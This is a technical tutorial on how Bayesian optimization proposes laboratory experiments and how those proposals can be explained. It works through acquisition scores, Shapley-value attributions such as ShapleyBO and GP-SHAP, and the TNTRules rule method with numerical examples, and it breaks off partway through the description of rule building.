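# Explaining Bayesian optimization recommendations to scientists and engineers

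## How Bayesian optimization picks an experiment, and what there is to explain

Bayesian optimization is a statistical method for finding good settings of a process when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a probabilistic model to past experiments and uses that model to propose the next one. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) traces the idea to Kushner in the 1960s and to Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s. He writes that the method is usually used when there are at most about twenty adjustable parameters, at most a few hundred trials are possible, and the process has no known structure that would make the search easy.

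Much laboratory work meets these conditions. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 design variables, with experiments that take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. Bayesian optimization can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a search over 4,500 possible catalyst formulations in which chemists tested only 107 and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random sampling reached 75%.

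The software usually gives the chemist a row of settings with no reason for them. Researchers have therefore begun to build explanations for these proposals. Following one proposal from start to finish helps show what such an explanation could contain.

### One reaction, step by step

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a coupling reaction and can adjust two parameters, temperature and catalyst loading (the amount of catalyst relative to the starting material, in mole percent). Temperature can range from 0 to 150 °C and loading from 0.1 to 10 mol%, as in the simulated reactions in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026).

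The conventional approach is to vary one factor at a time: fix the loading, find the best temperature, then fix that temperature and vary the loading. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* grants that this works but objects that it is inefficient with many variables and misses interactions between them. If a high loading pays off only at low temperature, a chemist who settled the temperature first may never find out. Bayesian optimization varies both together, in a loop:

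1. The chemist runs a few first experiments spread over the whole range. The workflow in *Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* (2025) places them by Sobol sampling, a scheme that covers a space evenly. No model exists yet, so coverage is the only reason for any of these points.
2. The software fits the surrogate, a model that predicts the yield at every untried combination and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
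3. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a single score.
4. The software searches for the combination with the highest score and proposes it.
5. The chemist runs the experiment and measures the yield. In the version that Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, describe, the user may also reject the proposal or substitute another.
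6. The new result joins the data, and the loop returns to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the chemist keeps either the best setting measured or the one with the highest predicted yield.

### What the surrogate puts out

The surrogate is most often a Gaussian process. For the purposes of explanation one can define it by its output: for any temperature and loading it returns two numbers, a predicted mean μ and a model uncertainty σ. According to the model, the true yield at that setting lies within μ ± 1.96σ with 95% probability. The formulas are

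$$\mu(x) = m + k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}(y - m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top}(K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}k(x)$$

Here *m* is the yield assumed before any data, *y* holds the measured yields, and σ_ε² is the variance of the measurement noise. The kernel function *k* sets how similar the yields at two settings should be, usually more similar the closer the settings are. *K* is the table of kernel values for each pair of measured settings, and *k*(*x*) lists the kernel values between those settings and the new one.

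Suppose the model starts from an assumed yield of 50% everywhere with σ = 20, repeats of an experiment scatter by 2 percentage points, and the first experiment gives 70%. At a nearby setting, where the kernel puts the correlation at 0.8, the formulas give μ = 65.8 and σ = 12.1. At a distant setting with correlation 0.2, they give μ = 54.0 and σ = 19.6. The result raises the nearby prediction and reduces its uncertainty, but barely changes the distant one.

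The measured yields *y* appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ. For a fixed kernel, a large σ therefore means only that nobody has measured close to this setting. In practice, software refits the kernel to the data, so the yields do affect σ indirectly. Measurement noise is separate from σ. Ten repeats at one setting would shrink σ there almost to nothing, but further repeats would still scatter by 2 points.

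### From two numbers to a score

Choosing a point because its predicted yield is high is exploitation, and choosing it because its yield is uncertain is exploration. The simplest score that combines them is the confidence bound. When the aim is to maximize, it is

$$\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$$

and the highest value wins. To minimize something, an impurity for instance, one uses μ(*x*) − λσ(*x*) and takes the lowest value. The constants β and λ do the same job: they set how many points of predicted yield one point of uncertainty is worth. The change of sign matters to anyone reading an explanation, because in the minimizing version a contribution that lowers the score makes the point more attractive.

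Suppose that after some rounds the best measured yield is 76%, and compare two candidates, with μ and σ in percentage points:

| Candidate | Temperature | Loading | μ | σ | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 °C | 2 mol% | 78 | 3 | 81 | 84 | 2.45 |
| B | 40 °C | 8 mol% | 66 | 10 | 76 | 86 | 0.83 |

With β = 1 the software proposes A, a small step from known good conditions. With β = 2 it proposes B, which the model predicts will do ten points worse than the best result so far. The switch comes at β = 12/7, or about 1.7. The measurements and predictions are the same in both cases, so a chemist puzzled by B would learn more from the value of β than from the chemistry. β also need not stay constant. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which proves performance guarantees for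 this rule, lets the weight on σ grow slowly with the number of rounds.

Expected improvement, the score in the last column, has no such dial in its basic form. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. One experiment remains, and afterwards the chemist must report a setting that she has measured. If the new yield beats the best so far, *f*\*, she gains the difference; if not, she reports the old setting and loses nothing. The score is the average gain under the surrogate's prediction:

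$$EI(x) = (\mu(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Because bad outcomes count as zero, a wider spread can only raise the average, which is how uncertainty comes to have value in a formula about improvement alone. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, subtract a small constant ξ from μ − *f*\* to push the rule toward exploration. In the example expected improvement selects A by a wide margin, so two standard rules disagree about the same two predictions.

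Thompson sampling draws one complete function at random from the surrogate and proposes the setting where that function peaks. If A and B were the only candidates and their yields were independent, it would propose B about one time in eight. An accurate explanation of that proposal would say that it resulted partly from the random draw.

*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (2026) still lists expected improvement and the confidence bound as the widely used acquisition functions, though a given package may use neither on its own. For example, HEBO, one of the packages Yu and colleagues cover, combines expected improvement, the confidence bound and the probability of any improvement by default.

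Proposals like B occur in real campaigns. *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation* reports a search in which expected improvement selected 53 of 376 possible conditions. The rule repeatedly picked uncertain conditions that did not obviously follow from the best one, and the search ended at a yield of 65%. The chemists credit these experiments with ruling out misleading directions, but they made that judgement afterwards. Someone asked to spend a day on such an experiment would want to know the reasons for it beforehand.

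### The surrogate, the score and the choice

"Why this experiment?" can be a request for an account of three different things.

An explanation can describe the surrogate by showing what yields the model predicts across the range and which parameter affects them. One example is a plot of predicted yield against temperature, averaged over loading. The plot describes the fitted model, so if the model is wrong about the reaction, the plot will be too, even if it shows the model's predictions accurately. It also leaves B unexplained, since B has a poor predicted yield.

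Explaining the score deals with that. Rodemann and colleagues apply Shapley values, which divide a number among the inputs that produced it, to the acquisition function rather than to the predicted result. For the confidence bound, they can split each parameter's share into the parts that come from the mean and from the uncertainty. For B, this might show that the high loading adds to the score through σ. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show their users separate bars for the score, the predicted mean and the uncertainty.

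Bayesian optimization chooses an experiment by comparing candidates. Rodemann and colleagues write that their Shapley values can tell users why a configuration "has been selected over others", but a Shapley value measures a point against the average score, and a chemist usually wants to know why the optimizer chose B over A. B's predicted yield is 12 points lower than A's, but with β = 2 its extra uncertainty adds 2 × 7 = 14 points to its score, so B wins by 2. An explanation of B alone would not show how small that margin is.

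The choice of experiment also depends on how the optimizer searches for the highest score and breaks ties. Srinivas and colleagues note that the confidence bound generally has several peaks, so finding the highest can be hard, and Frazier's version of expected improvement breaks ties arbitrarily. If the search stopped on a lower peak, the proposed experiment's score would be easy to explain, but the experiment would have been selected by accident.

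### One point or the whole space, during the run or after it

A local explanation concerns one setting, such as "B scores highly because nobody has tried high loadings at low temperatures." A global explanation concerns the model over the whole range of settings, such as "Yield peaks between 85 and 105 °C at loadings under 3 mol%."

*Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) distinguishes online explanations, given while the algorithm runs, from post-hoc explanations, given after it finishes. Online explanations suit drug discovery and materials research, where an expert decides which experiment to run next. Post-hoc explanations suit engineers who calibrate engines or align lasers. These engineers take no part in the run but receive its recommended settings, and they need to know which settings they can still adjust and by how much. The paper's method gives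 them rules that link ranges of parameters to a predicted result.

In the literature, the two distinctions tend to coincide. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) surveys post-hoc methods that describe the search space or the surrogate, and online methods that explain single candidates. This pairing isn't necessary. A chemist halfway through a campaign may want the global picture, and a reviewer may ask afterwards why anyone ran experiment 14. Answering the reviewer requires the surrogate as fitted to the first 13 results, since the final model would have scored that point differently.

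The same paper gives a reason why methods for explaining ordinary predictive models do not carry over directly to optimizers. Those methods typically justify a single label, whereas an optimizer returns a set of parameter values as one step in the search for an unknown optimum.

### What a scientist asks of a proposal

Humer, Nicholls and colleagues (2024), in *CIME4R*, worked with chemists on a tool for analysing reaction campaigns and set down what the chemists needed from it. Applied to a single proposal, those needs come to roughly these questions:

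- What have we already tried, and how far is this setting from it?
- What yield does the model predict here, and how uncertain is the prediction? μ and σ answer this directly, if the software displays them.
- Is the point here for its predicted yield or for its uncertainty? Only the score can settle that.
- Which parameters drive the prediction, singly or in combination? Humer and colleagues give the case of a low temperature that helps with one substrate and hurts with every other reagent.
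- Does that agree with what I know of the chemistry?
- How have the predictions changed since the last round?
- Why not the experiment I would have run? This is a question about the choice.
- Do I follow the suggestion or overrule it?

After the campaign, the chemists want to know whether a poor result came from their own decisions or the model's recommendations, and what they can carry over from a good result to the next reaction.

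### When the selector is a trained network

So far, every score has come from a formula that a chemist could check on a calculator. Some recent systems replace part of this calculation with a neural network, and which part they replace determines what a chemist can still check. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues train the surrogate on related earlier tasks and keep expected improvement as the scoring rule. A network produces μ and σ instead of a kernel, but a chemist can still check how the score is calculated from them.

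*NeuroPareto* (2026), a system for problems with several objectives, scores candidates with a small network. The network uses the surrogate's means and several uncertainty signals to predict how much a candidate will improve the set of best trade-offs found so far and how much diversity it will add to that set. It trains during the run on the actual improvements from past candidates. The paper reports substantially better results than fixed rules when the budget is tight.

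*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) goes further and trains the acquisition function by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's behaviour to increase the reward it receives. Nobody can label the correct score for a candidate, so the network learns from synthetic tasks how to score candidates in ways that increase the reward.

A scorer of this type has no β to look up and no exploration term. Shapley values can still be computed for its output, since they need only a function to evaluate, but they no longer split cleanly into a mean part and an uncertainty part, because that split depended on a formula that added the two. Expected improvement is also derived from an explicit goal, whereas a trained scorer learns whatever behavior happened to earn its designers' chosen reward on the training tasks. On a new reaction, that behavior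 may serve a different goal.

### Information, yield or something else

Even with a fixed formula, the purpose of an experiment is less clear than it looks. Srinivas and colleagues compare three rules. Picking the largest σ is a provably good way to learn the whole function, but wasteful if one only wants its maximum. Picking the largest μ is too greedy and tends to get stuck on a minor peak. The confidence bound combines μ and σ, using the uncertainty term to help find high values. Entropy search, which Frazier also covers, scores a candidate by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies, a narrower goal than learning how the whole reaction behaves.

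Laboratories differ in the same way. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (Scragg, 2026) contrasts automated laboratories built to improve a figure of merit with those built to produce data about the underlying physics, which have to test poor conditions on purpose. Candidate B could come from either kind, or from a score that rewards something besides yield and knowledge. NeuroPareto's score includes diversity, and one of the scores that Luna Gutierrez and colleagues use includes experts' stated preferences. When an explanation attributes a proposal to uncertainty, the chemist still has to ask whether the experiment is meant to provide information about her reaction, improve the yield, or serve another goal that nobody mentioned to her.

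## Attributing a proposed experiment to its parameters

A chemist sets the temperature and the catalyst loading separately, but the optimizer gives the pair a single score. Dividing that score to show how much each setting contributed is awkward when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Rodemann and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They treat the parameters as the players and the proposal's score as the winnings.

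### Dividing a score between temperature and catalyst

Suppose the software ranks settings by μ + 2σ, where μ is the predicted yield and σ is the model's uncertainty. It proposes a setting with a μ of 70% and a σ of 8 points, for a score of 86. Over the whole allowed range, μ averages 50% and σ averages 6 points, for a score of 62. The proposed setting scores 24 points above the average, and the Shapley value divides these 24 points between the setting's two parameters.

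To see what temperature contributes, hold it at the proposed value, let the loading vary over its whole range, and average again. Then do the same for the loading:

| Held at the proposed value | Average μ | Average σ | Average μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 6 | 62 |
| Temperature | 62 | 5 | 72 |
| Catalyst loading | 54 | 9 | 72 |
| Both | 70 | 8 | 86 |

Fixing the temperature first raises μ from 50 to 62, a gain of 12. Fixing it after the loading raises μ from 54 to 70, a gain of 16. The gain depends on the order because the parameters interact, and nothing in the problem favours either order. The Shapley value for temperature is the average of the two gains, 14. For the loading, the gains are 4 and 8, so its Shapley value is 6. The same calculation for σ gives −1 for temperature and +3 for the loading, in either order.

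Each point of σ counts double in this score, so temperature's total is 14 − 2 = 12 and the loading's is 6 + 6 = 12. A chart of the totals would show two equal bars, although the reasons behind them differ. Temperature's share comes from the good yield the model predicts there. Half of the loading's share comes from the lack of experiments near it, and a chemist who has run this reaction at similar loadings in another project could reasonably discount that half.

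With *p* parameters, the share of parameter *j* is

$$\phi_j(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *P* is the set of all parameters, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when the parameters in *S* take their proposed values and the others vary. The bracket is the gain from fixing *j* once the parameters in *S* are fixed. The fraction in front is the proportion of all parameter orders in which exactly the parameters in *S* come before *j*. With two parameters, this fraction is one half for each of the two possible sets *S*, as above.

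Two properties of this formula matter for explaining proposals. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole difference from the average:

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j(v)=v(P)-v(\emptyset)$$

Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two quantities, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares of those quantities:

$$\phi_j(a v_1+b v_2)=a\,\phi_j(v_1)+b\,\phi_j(v_2)$$

In the example, the shares of 12 and 12 add up to 24 because of efficiency, and linearity allowed μ and σ to be treated separately. The formula also gives zero to a parameter that never changes the score, and equal shares to two parameters that have the same effect on it.

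Simpler methods lack that last property. Croppi's master's thesis, *Explaining Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (2021), which laid the groundwork for Rodemann and colleagues' method, compares Shapley values with ablation analysis. Ablation starts from a reference setting and switches one parameter at a time to its new value, always making the switch that helps most. Croppi tested both methods on the score θ₁ + θ₂θ₃, moving every parameter from 0.5 to 0. Although θ₂ and θ₃ have identical roles, ablation attributed 31% of the change to θ₂ and 3% to θ₃, because once θ₂ is zero, switching θ₃ has no further effect. The estimated Shapley values were 21% and 17%, and the exact values are one sixth each.

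### Splitting each share by reason

Rodemann and colleagues call their method ShapleyBO. They released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2025. Linearity is what lets it split each share of the acquisition score into a mean part and an uncertainty part. For the minimizing form of the confidence bound, the split is

$$\phi_j(\mu-\lambda\sigma)=\phi_j(\mu)-\lambda\,\phi_j(\sigma)$$

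A score with more terms separates into more parts. Some processes are noisier at some settings than at others, and an engineer may want to avoid the noisy settings even if their average result is good. Rodemann and colleagues handle this with a risk-averse score, μ − τσ + αε, where σ is the model uncertainty, ε is the estimated measurement noise, and τ and α are weights. Model uncertainty makes a point more attractive under this score and measurement noise makes it less attractive, so an explanation that combined them as "uncertainty" would hide their opposite effects.

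They also define a score with a fourth term for uncertainty about the surrogate's assumptions. To compute it, they fit the Gaussian process with a range of prior means instead of one and measure how far the resulting predictions spread. The mathematics for this term currently covers only one parameter, so they can measure how much this uncertainty contributes to a proposal's score but cannot divide that contribution among several parameters.

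Expected improvement, the default rule in *Bgolearn* (2026), a software package for materials research, does not separate in this way. Its formula is the sum of (μ − *f*\*)Φ(*Z*) and σφ(*Z*), and both terms depend on both the mean and the uncertainty because *Z* = (μ − *f*\*)/σ. For the earlier candidate B (μ = 66, σ = 10, best yield so far 76), the terms are −1.59 and +2.42. If σ rises to 12, the first term falls to −2.02 even though the predicted mean has not changed. Each parameter's share of the total expected improvement can still be computed, but Croppi leaves the split between mean and uncertainty to future work.

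### Two tests with known answers

A real reaction offers no correct attribution to compare with, so Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO on functions they had written down themselves. The first is a four-parameter "hyper-ellipsoid",

$$f(\theta)=\theta_1^2+2\theta_2^2+3\theta_3^2+4\theta_4^2$$

with each parameter between −5.12 and 5.12. The aim is to minimize it, and the minimum is zero, where all four parameters are zero. They ran the optimizer 30 times for 60 iterations, once with λ = 1 and once with λ = 10, and averaged the shares over the runs. They expected larger shares for the parameters with larger coefficients. Croppi gives the figures:

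| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, iteration 59: mean part | −7.20 | −14.64 | −24.63 | −36.58 |
| λ = 1, iteration 59: uncertainty part | +1.85 | +2.50 | +3.51 | +4.02 |
| λ = 10, iterations 1–10: mean part | +8.43 | +10.97 | +9.05 | +2.42 |
| λ = 10, iterations 1–10: uncertainty part | −41.47 | −41.33 | −46.73 | −41.30 |
| λ = 10, iteration 59: mean part | −8.09 | −16.22 | −25.31 | −36.99 |
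| λ = 10, iteration 59: uncertainty part | +4.27 | +8.08 | +12.99 | +18.22 |

The uncertainty parts already include the factor −λ, so each parameter's two parts add up to its total. Since lower is better here, a negative entry counts in favour of the proposal.

With λ = 10, the scores of the first ten proposals came entirely from uncertainty, and their predicted values were worse than average. By iteration 59, the mean and uncertainty parts had swapped signs. The mean part overtook the uncertainty part after about 10 iterations for θ₄ and about 25 for θ₁. Early contributions varied widely around their averages, and θ₄'s uncertainty part had a standard deviation of 39. With λ = 1, the optimizer went almost straight to the minimum and the shares barely changed during the run.

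The mean parts are easy to check by hand because the function is a sum of separate terms. The true share of θⱼ at the minimum is −*j* times 8.74, the average of θⱼ² over the range, which gives −8.7, −17.5, −26.2 and −35.0 for *j* = 1 to 4. The shares for λ = 10 are all within 8% of these values, but those for λ = 1 are off by as much as 18%, probably because the optimizer took few measurements far from the minimum, which made the surrogate's average over the whole range less accurate.

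In the second test the noise depends on the setting. The function is θ₁² + 2θ₂², with both parameters between −15 and 15, and the noise term is 30·|θ₁ − 15| + 0.3·|θ₂ − 15|. So θ₂ has more effect on the result, while θ₁ controls nearly all the noise. Rodemann and colleagues used the risk-averse score and again averaged over 30 runs of 60 iterations:

| Parameter | Mean part | Model-uncertainty part | Noise part |
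|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | −48.48 | +4.20 | −87.27 |
| θ₂ | −157.73 | +6.88 | +0.24 |

The method found the built-in pattern. θ₂ has the larger mean part, and θ₁ has almost all of the noise part.

A positive entry in the model-uncertainty column counts against the proposed point, though it is easy to misread as a push toward exploration. Rodemann and colleagues also print the shares for single iterations with their totals, and the columns add up without adjustment, apart from small discrepancies, so the entries already include the signs and weights. For θ₂ in the first iteration, −163.1 + 2.2 + 1.5 = −159.4. The proposals had a lower σ than the average setting, and the +6.88 for θ₂ means that θ₂ worked against exploration.

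Both tests are fairly easy because each function is a sum of one-parameter terms. The parameters therefore do not interact in the true result, and interactions are the main reason to prefer Shapley values to a simpler method. Croppi asks for more demanding test functions. The conference version by Rodemann and colleagues also leaves open whether the shares stay stable when the kernel, noise or random seed changes.

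### Computing the shares

The number of subsets in the formula doubles with each added parameter. With 15 parameters there are 32,768, and each needs its own average over the search space. ShapleyBO estimates the shares by random sampling instead. For temperature, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random setting from the search space and a random order of the parameters.
2. Build a mixed setting. Temperature and every parameter before it in the order take their proposed values, and the rest take their random values.
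3. Build a second mixed setting that differs only in having the random temperature.
4. Subtract the second setting's score from the first's.
5. Repeat *K* times and average the differences.

The calculation must use the same random draws for μ and σ, or the two parts will not combine correctly. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many draws.

These steps require no laboratory experiments because they only evaluate the surrogate. Croppi also explained a run that tuned seven settings of a neural network. Explaining one proposal took 20,000 samples and 243 seconds on an ordinary computer, and explaining every proposal in the run took about two hours on four processor cores. Four minutes is short compared with an experiment that lasts a day, but it would be too slow for an instrument that makes a measurement every few seconds. MCML (2025), the Munich machine-learning centre to which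 several of the researchers belong, lists larger numbers of parameters and more complex functions as open challenges for the method.

Croppi checks whether *K* is large enough using efficiency, the property that the exact shares add up to the proposal's score minus the average score. *K* passes if the sum of the estimated shares differs from this total by less than the smallest gap between any two parameters' shares. The reasoning is that even if the whole error belonged to one parameter, correcting it would not change the ranking. ShapleyBO applies the check to the total score, the mean and the uncertainty, and all three must pass. In the neural-network example, values of *K* from 100 to 15,000 failed and 20,000 passed.

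The check has two weaknesses. Errors in different parameters can cancel in the sum, so a small miss does not guarantee accurate shares. Also, when two parameters have equal true shares, as temperature and loading do in the worked example, the estimated gap shrinks toward zero as the estimates improve, so *K* may keep failing however accurate the estimates are. Error bars on the individual shares, which Croppi's software also draws, would be more informative in that case.

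Sampling is unnecessary for some surrogates. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, compute exact shares for models whose kernel is a product of one factor per parameter. The computing time grows with the square of the number of parameters instead of doubling with each added parameter. They remove a parameter by replacing its kernel factor with 1, whereas ShapleyBO averages over the parameter's possible values, so the two methods can give different shares for the same model. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) achieves the same scaling for another class of Gaussian process and computes how uncertain the shares are.

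### Better than which average?

Every share depends on the average that the proposal is compared with. Suppose the worked example came from an earlier round, when σ averaged 10 over the range instead of 6. The proposal's σ of 8 would then be below average, and the uncertainty parts would add up to −4 points instead of +4, even though the proposed setting and its predictions were the same. Similarly, if an engineer widened the temperature range to include temperatures where the reaction fails, the average yield would drop and temperature's share would probably grow.

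Croppi points out that comparing a proposal with the whole space biases the explanation towards a favourable mean part and an unfavourable uncertainty part, even when the proposal is quite exploratory for that stage. This happens because, after a few rounds, most proposals have a much better predicted result than the average setting, and a lower σ, since the optimizer has been measuring nearby. In the neural-network run, the proposal in iteration 61 had a fairly high σ and a poor predicted result, but most of its parameters still had unfavourable uncertainty parts. Croppi advises treating the uncertainty part as a matter of degree, so that a smaller penalty than usual indicates more exploration.

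One remedy is to average only over settings near the proposal. But nearby settings have similar scores, so there is less difference to divide among the parameters, and their shares are harder to tell apart. The comparison group also changes with every round, which makes it hard to follow a parameter's share through the campaign. Croppi suggests averaging over the whole space to follow the campaign and over nearby settings to examine a single proposal.

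The averaging can also include experiments that nobody could run, because ShapleyBO combines proposed values with random ones as if the parameters were independent. If the solvent boils at 80 °C, some combinations will pair it with a temperature of 140 °C, and the surrogate will still return a μ and a σ for them. Combining values this way does no harm when every combination in the range is feasible, but otherwise part of the explanation depends on predictions for impossible reactions.

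The shares also change when the surrogate does. Croppi explained the mean prediction for one neural-network proposal twice, first with the surrogate that had produced the proposal and then with the final one. The learning rate's share went from −0.010 to −0.007 and the share for the maximum number of units per layer went from −0.009 to −0.012, which reversed their order by magnitude.

### "Why not my experiment?"

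Shapley values can also explain why the software proposed its experiment instead of the one a chemist had in mind. A comparison with the average is not enough for this, so one computes the values for both settings and subtracts.

Suppose that in the worked example she would have run a setting with μ = 74 and σ = 4, which scores 82. Suppose also that its shares are +15 from μ and −1 from σ for temperature, and +9 and −1 for the loading. With σ counted double, the comparison is:

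| | Temperature | Catalyst loading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's proposal | 14 − 2 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 24 |
| Chemist's experiment | 15 − 2 = 13 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 20 |
| Difference | −1 + 0 = −1 | −3 + 8 = +5 | +4 |

The average score cancels, and the total of 4 is the gap between 86 and 82. The last row shows that her experiment has the better predicted yield and that the software's proposal scores higher because of the uncertainty around its catalyst loading. If she already knows what happens at that loading, she has a specific reason to overrule the proposal.

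However, subtracting one set of shares from the other can assign part of the difference to temperature even if both settings have the same temperature. When parameters interact, the effect of a given temperature depends on the loading, and each set of shares attributes part of that interaction to temperature. Something similar happened in Croppi's neural-network run. The proposals in iterations 95 and 108 were similar except for the learning rate, and their predicted errors were almost identical (0.2226 and 0.2229), but the learning rate's share of the mean part fell from 17% to 2%. Refitting the surrogate may explain some of the shift, but the share it lost went to parameters whose values had hardly changed.

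Croppi discusses a version of the Shapley value by Sundararajan and Najmi that avoids the problem by comparing the proposal with one chosen setting instead of an average. Parameters outside *S* take their values from the chosen setting, so *v*(*S*) is the score of a single mixed setting. Croppi suggests using the best setting so far for the comparison, but the chemist's own experiment would work equally well. The example then needs only two more scores. Suppose the proposed temperature with her loading scores 79, and her temperature with the proposed loading scores 84. Switching the temperature to the proposed value changes the score by −3 if it is switched first and +2 if it is switched second. For the loading, the changes are +2 and +7. Averaging over the two orders gives temperature a share of −0.5 and loading a share of +4.5, which again add up to 4. A parameter with the same value in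 both settings gets a share of exactly zero.

This version also needs no assumption about how the parameters vary over the space. The mixed settings still have to make chemical sense, but with a handful of parameters a chemist could check every setting.

### Explanations of the surrogate alone

Several older tools describe what the surrogate has learned and leave the acquisition score out. The simplest is to read the kernel's length scales. Croppi's surrogate uses a Matérn kernel,

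$$k(d)=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,d}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,d/\ell}$$

where *d* is the distance between two settings and ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ for temperature is 50 °C, two reactions 10 °C apart have a correlation of 0.95. If it is 10 °C, the correlation is 0.48. When the software fits a separate length scale to each parameter, a short one shows that the result changes quickly along that parameter. As Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, point out, this is a global measure of importance that applies to no prediction in particular, and only some kernels provide it. It also gives no direction, so a chemist could learn that temperature matters without learning whether to raise it.

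The partial dependence plot mentioned earlier does show direction, because it plots average predicted yield against one parameter. In the worked example, 62 is the height of the temperature curve at the proposed temperature, and 54 is the height of the loading curve at the proposed loading. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) warns that these plots can mislead when the data come from Bayesian optimization. The optimizer concentrates its measurements in promising regions, so elsewhere the curve averages over predictions with little data behind them. The paper adds confidence bands based on the surrogate's uncertainty and divides the space into smaller regions so that the curve is more reliable in the regions that matter.

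Chau and colleagues introduce GP-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the predicted result and puts an error bar on each. A Gaussian process describes many functions that would fit the data, and each would give a slightly different Shapley value for temperature. Chau and colleagues show that these values follow a normal distribution and derive its mean and covariance directly, which takes less computation than sampling many functions and explaining each one. In a model trained on breast-cancer data, two features had similar average Shapley values, but the error bar for one was much wider. CoExBO, a system for designing batteries with an expert's help, builds on this method.

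The uncertainty parts in ShapleyBO and the error bars in GP-SHAP measure different things, though they look alike on a chart. ShapleyBO's parts show how much each parameter raises or lowers σ at the proposed point. GP-SHAP's error bars show how uncertain each parameter's effect on the predicted result is. Chau and colleagues prove that the variance of a parameter's share of the prediction is not the same as its share of the prediction's variance. In the worked example, temperature lowers σ by 1, so its part is −1, a value no error bar could take. The −1 also doesn't mean that temperature's +14 is reliable. If the data barely constrain the effect of temperature, its share could be 14 ± 12, and a chemist who thinks the proposed temperature is wrong would have good reason to trust her own judgement.

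The mean shares can also differ between the two methods, because ShapleyBO averages over the whole search space, whereas GP-SHAP averages over settings distributed like the data. GP-SHAP therefore avoids impossible combinations, but in an optimization campaign the optimizer chose most of the data. Late in a run, GP-SHAP would compare a proposal mainly with other good settings, so a parameter already set well in every recent experiment would receive a small share.

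## Turning the fitted model into rules

Shapley values for the last proposal give little help to an engineer who adjusts an optimizer's final settings by hand. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, software tunes a laser on a simple simulator. The simulator may not measure exactly what the expert wants from the real laser, so she changes the settings afterwards, and she may want to know whether a quite different combination would work as well.

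Their post-hoc method, TNTRules (short for "tune–no-tune rules"), gives her a ranked list of IF-THEN rules. They released it in 2024 and revised it in 2025 as a successor to RXBO, an earlier rule method by the same three researchers. RXBO did not account for uncertainty when it grouped settings and could not identify several separate optima.

### Sampling the surrogate instead of the experiments

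Rule methods for ordinary predictive models start from the model's training data. In Bayesian optimization, those data are the finished experiments, which are few and mostly close to the good settings. *Symbolic Explanations for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with formulas instead of rules. The optimizer's uneven sampling distorted formulas fitted directly to its trials, while formulas fitted to the surrogate came closer to the true relationship.

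TNTRules therefore spreads new points evenly over the whole space and takes the surrogate's prediction at each one, which requires no new experiments. Sampling evenly shares a drawback with the partial dependence plots that Moosbauer and colleagues examined. A prediction at 140 °C, far from any experiment, counts as much as one at 64 °C.

### Building a rule

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw settings at random, with equal probability everywhere in the search space. The neural-network tests described below used 1,000.
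2. Compute the surrogate's μ and σ at each setting.
3. Cluster the points by their settings, μ and σ together. Each point starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. This produces a tree of merges.
4. Prune the tree. A merge stands only if the variance of the predicted means in the merged group is no larger than a threshold, *t*ₛ.
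5. Turn each remaining group into a rule. The IF part runs from the smallest to the largest value of each parameter in the group. The THEN part runs from the lowest μ − 2σ to the highest μ + 2σ.
6. Score and rank the rules, and drop those with low scores.
7. Show the engineer which parameters to tune and which to leave alone.

Suppose one group consists of three points that differ only in temperature:

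| Temperature | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 78 | 2 | 74 | 82 |
| 64 °C | 81 | 1 | 79 | 83 |
| 68 °C | 80 | 3 | 74 | 86 |

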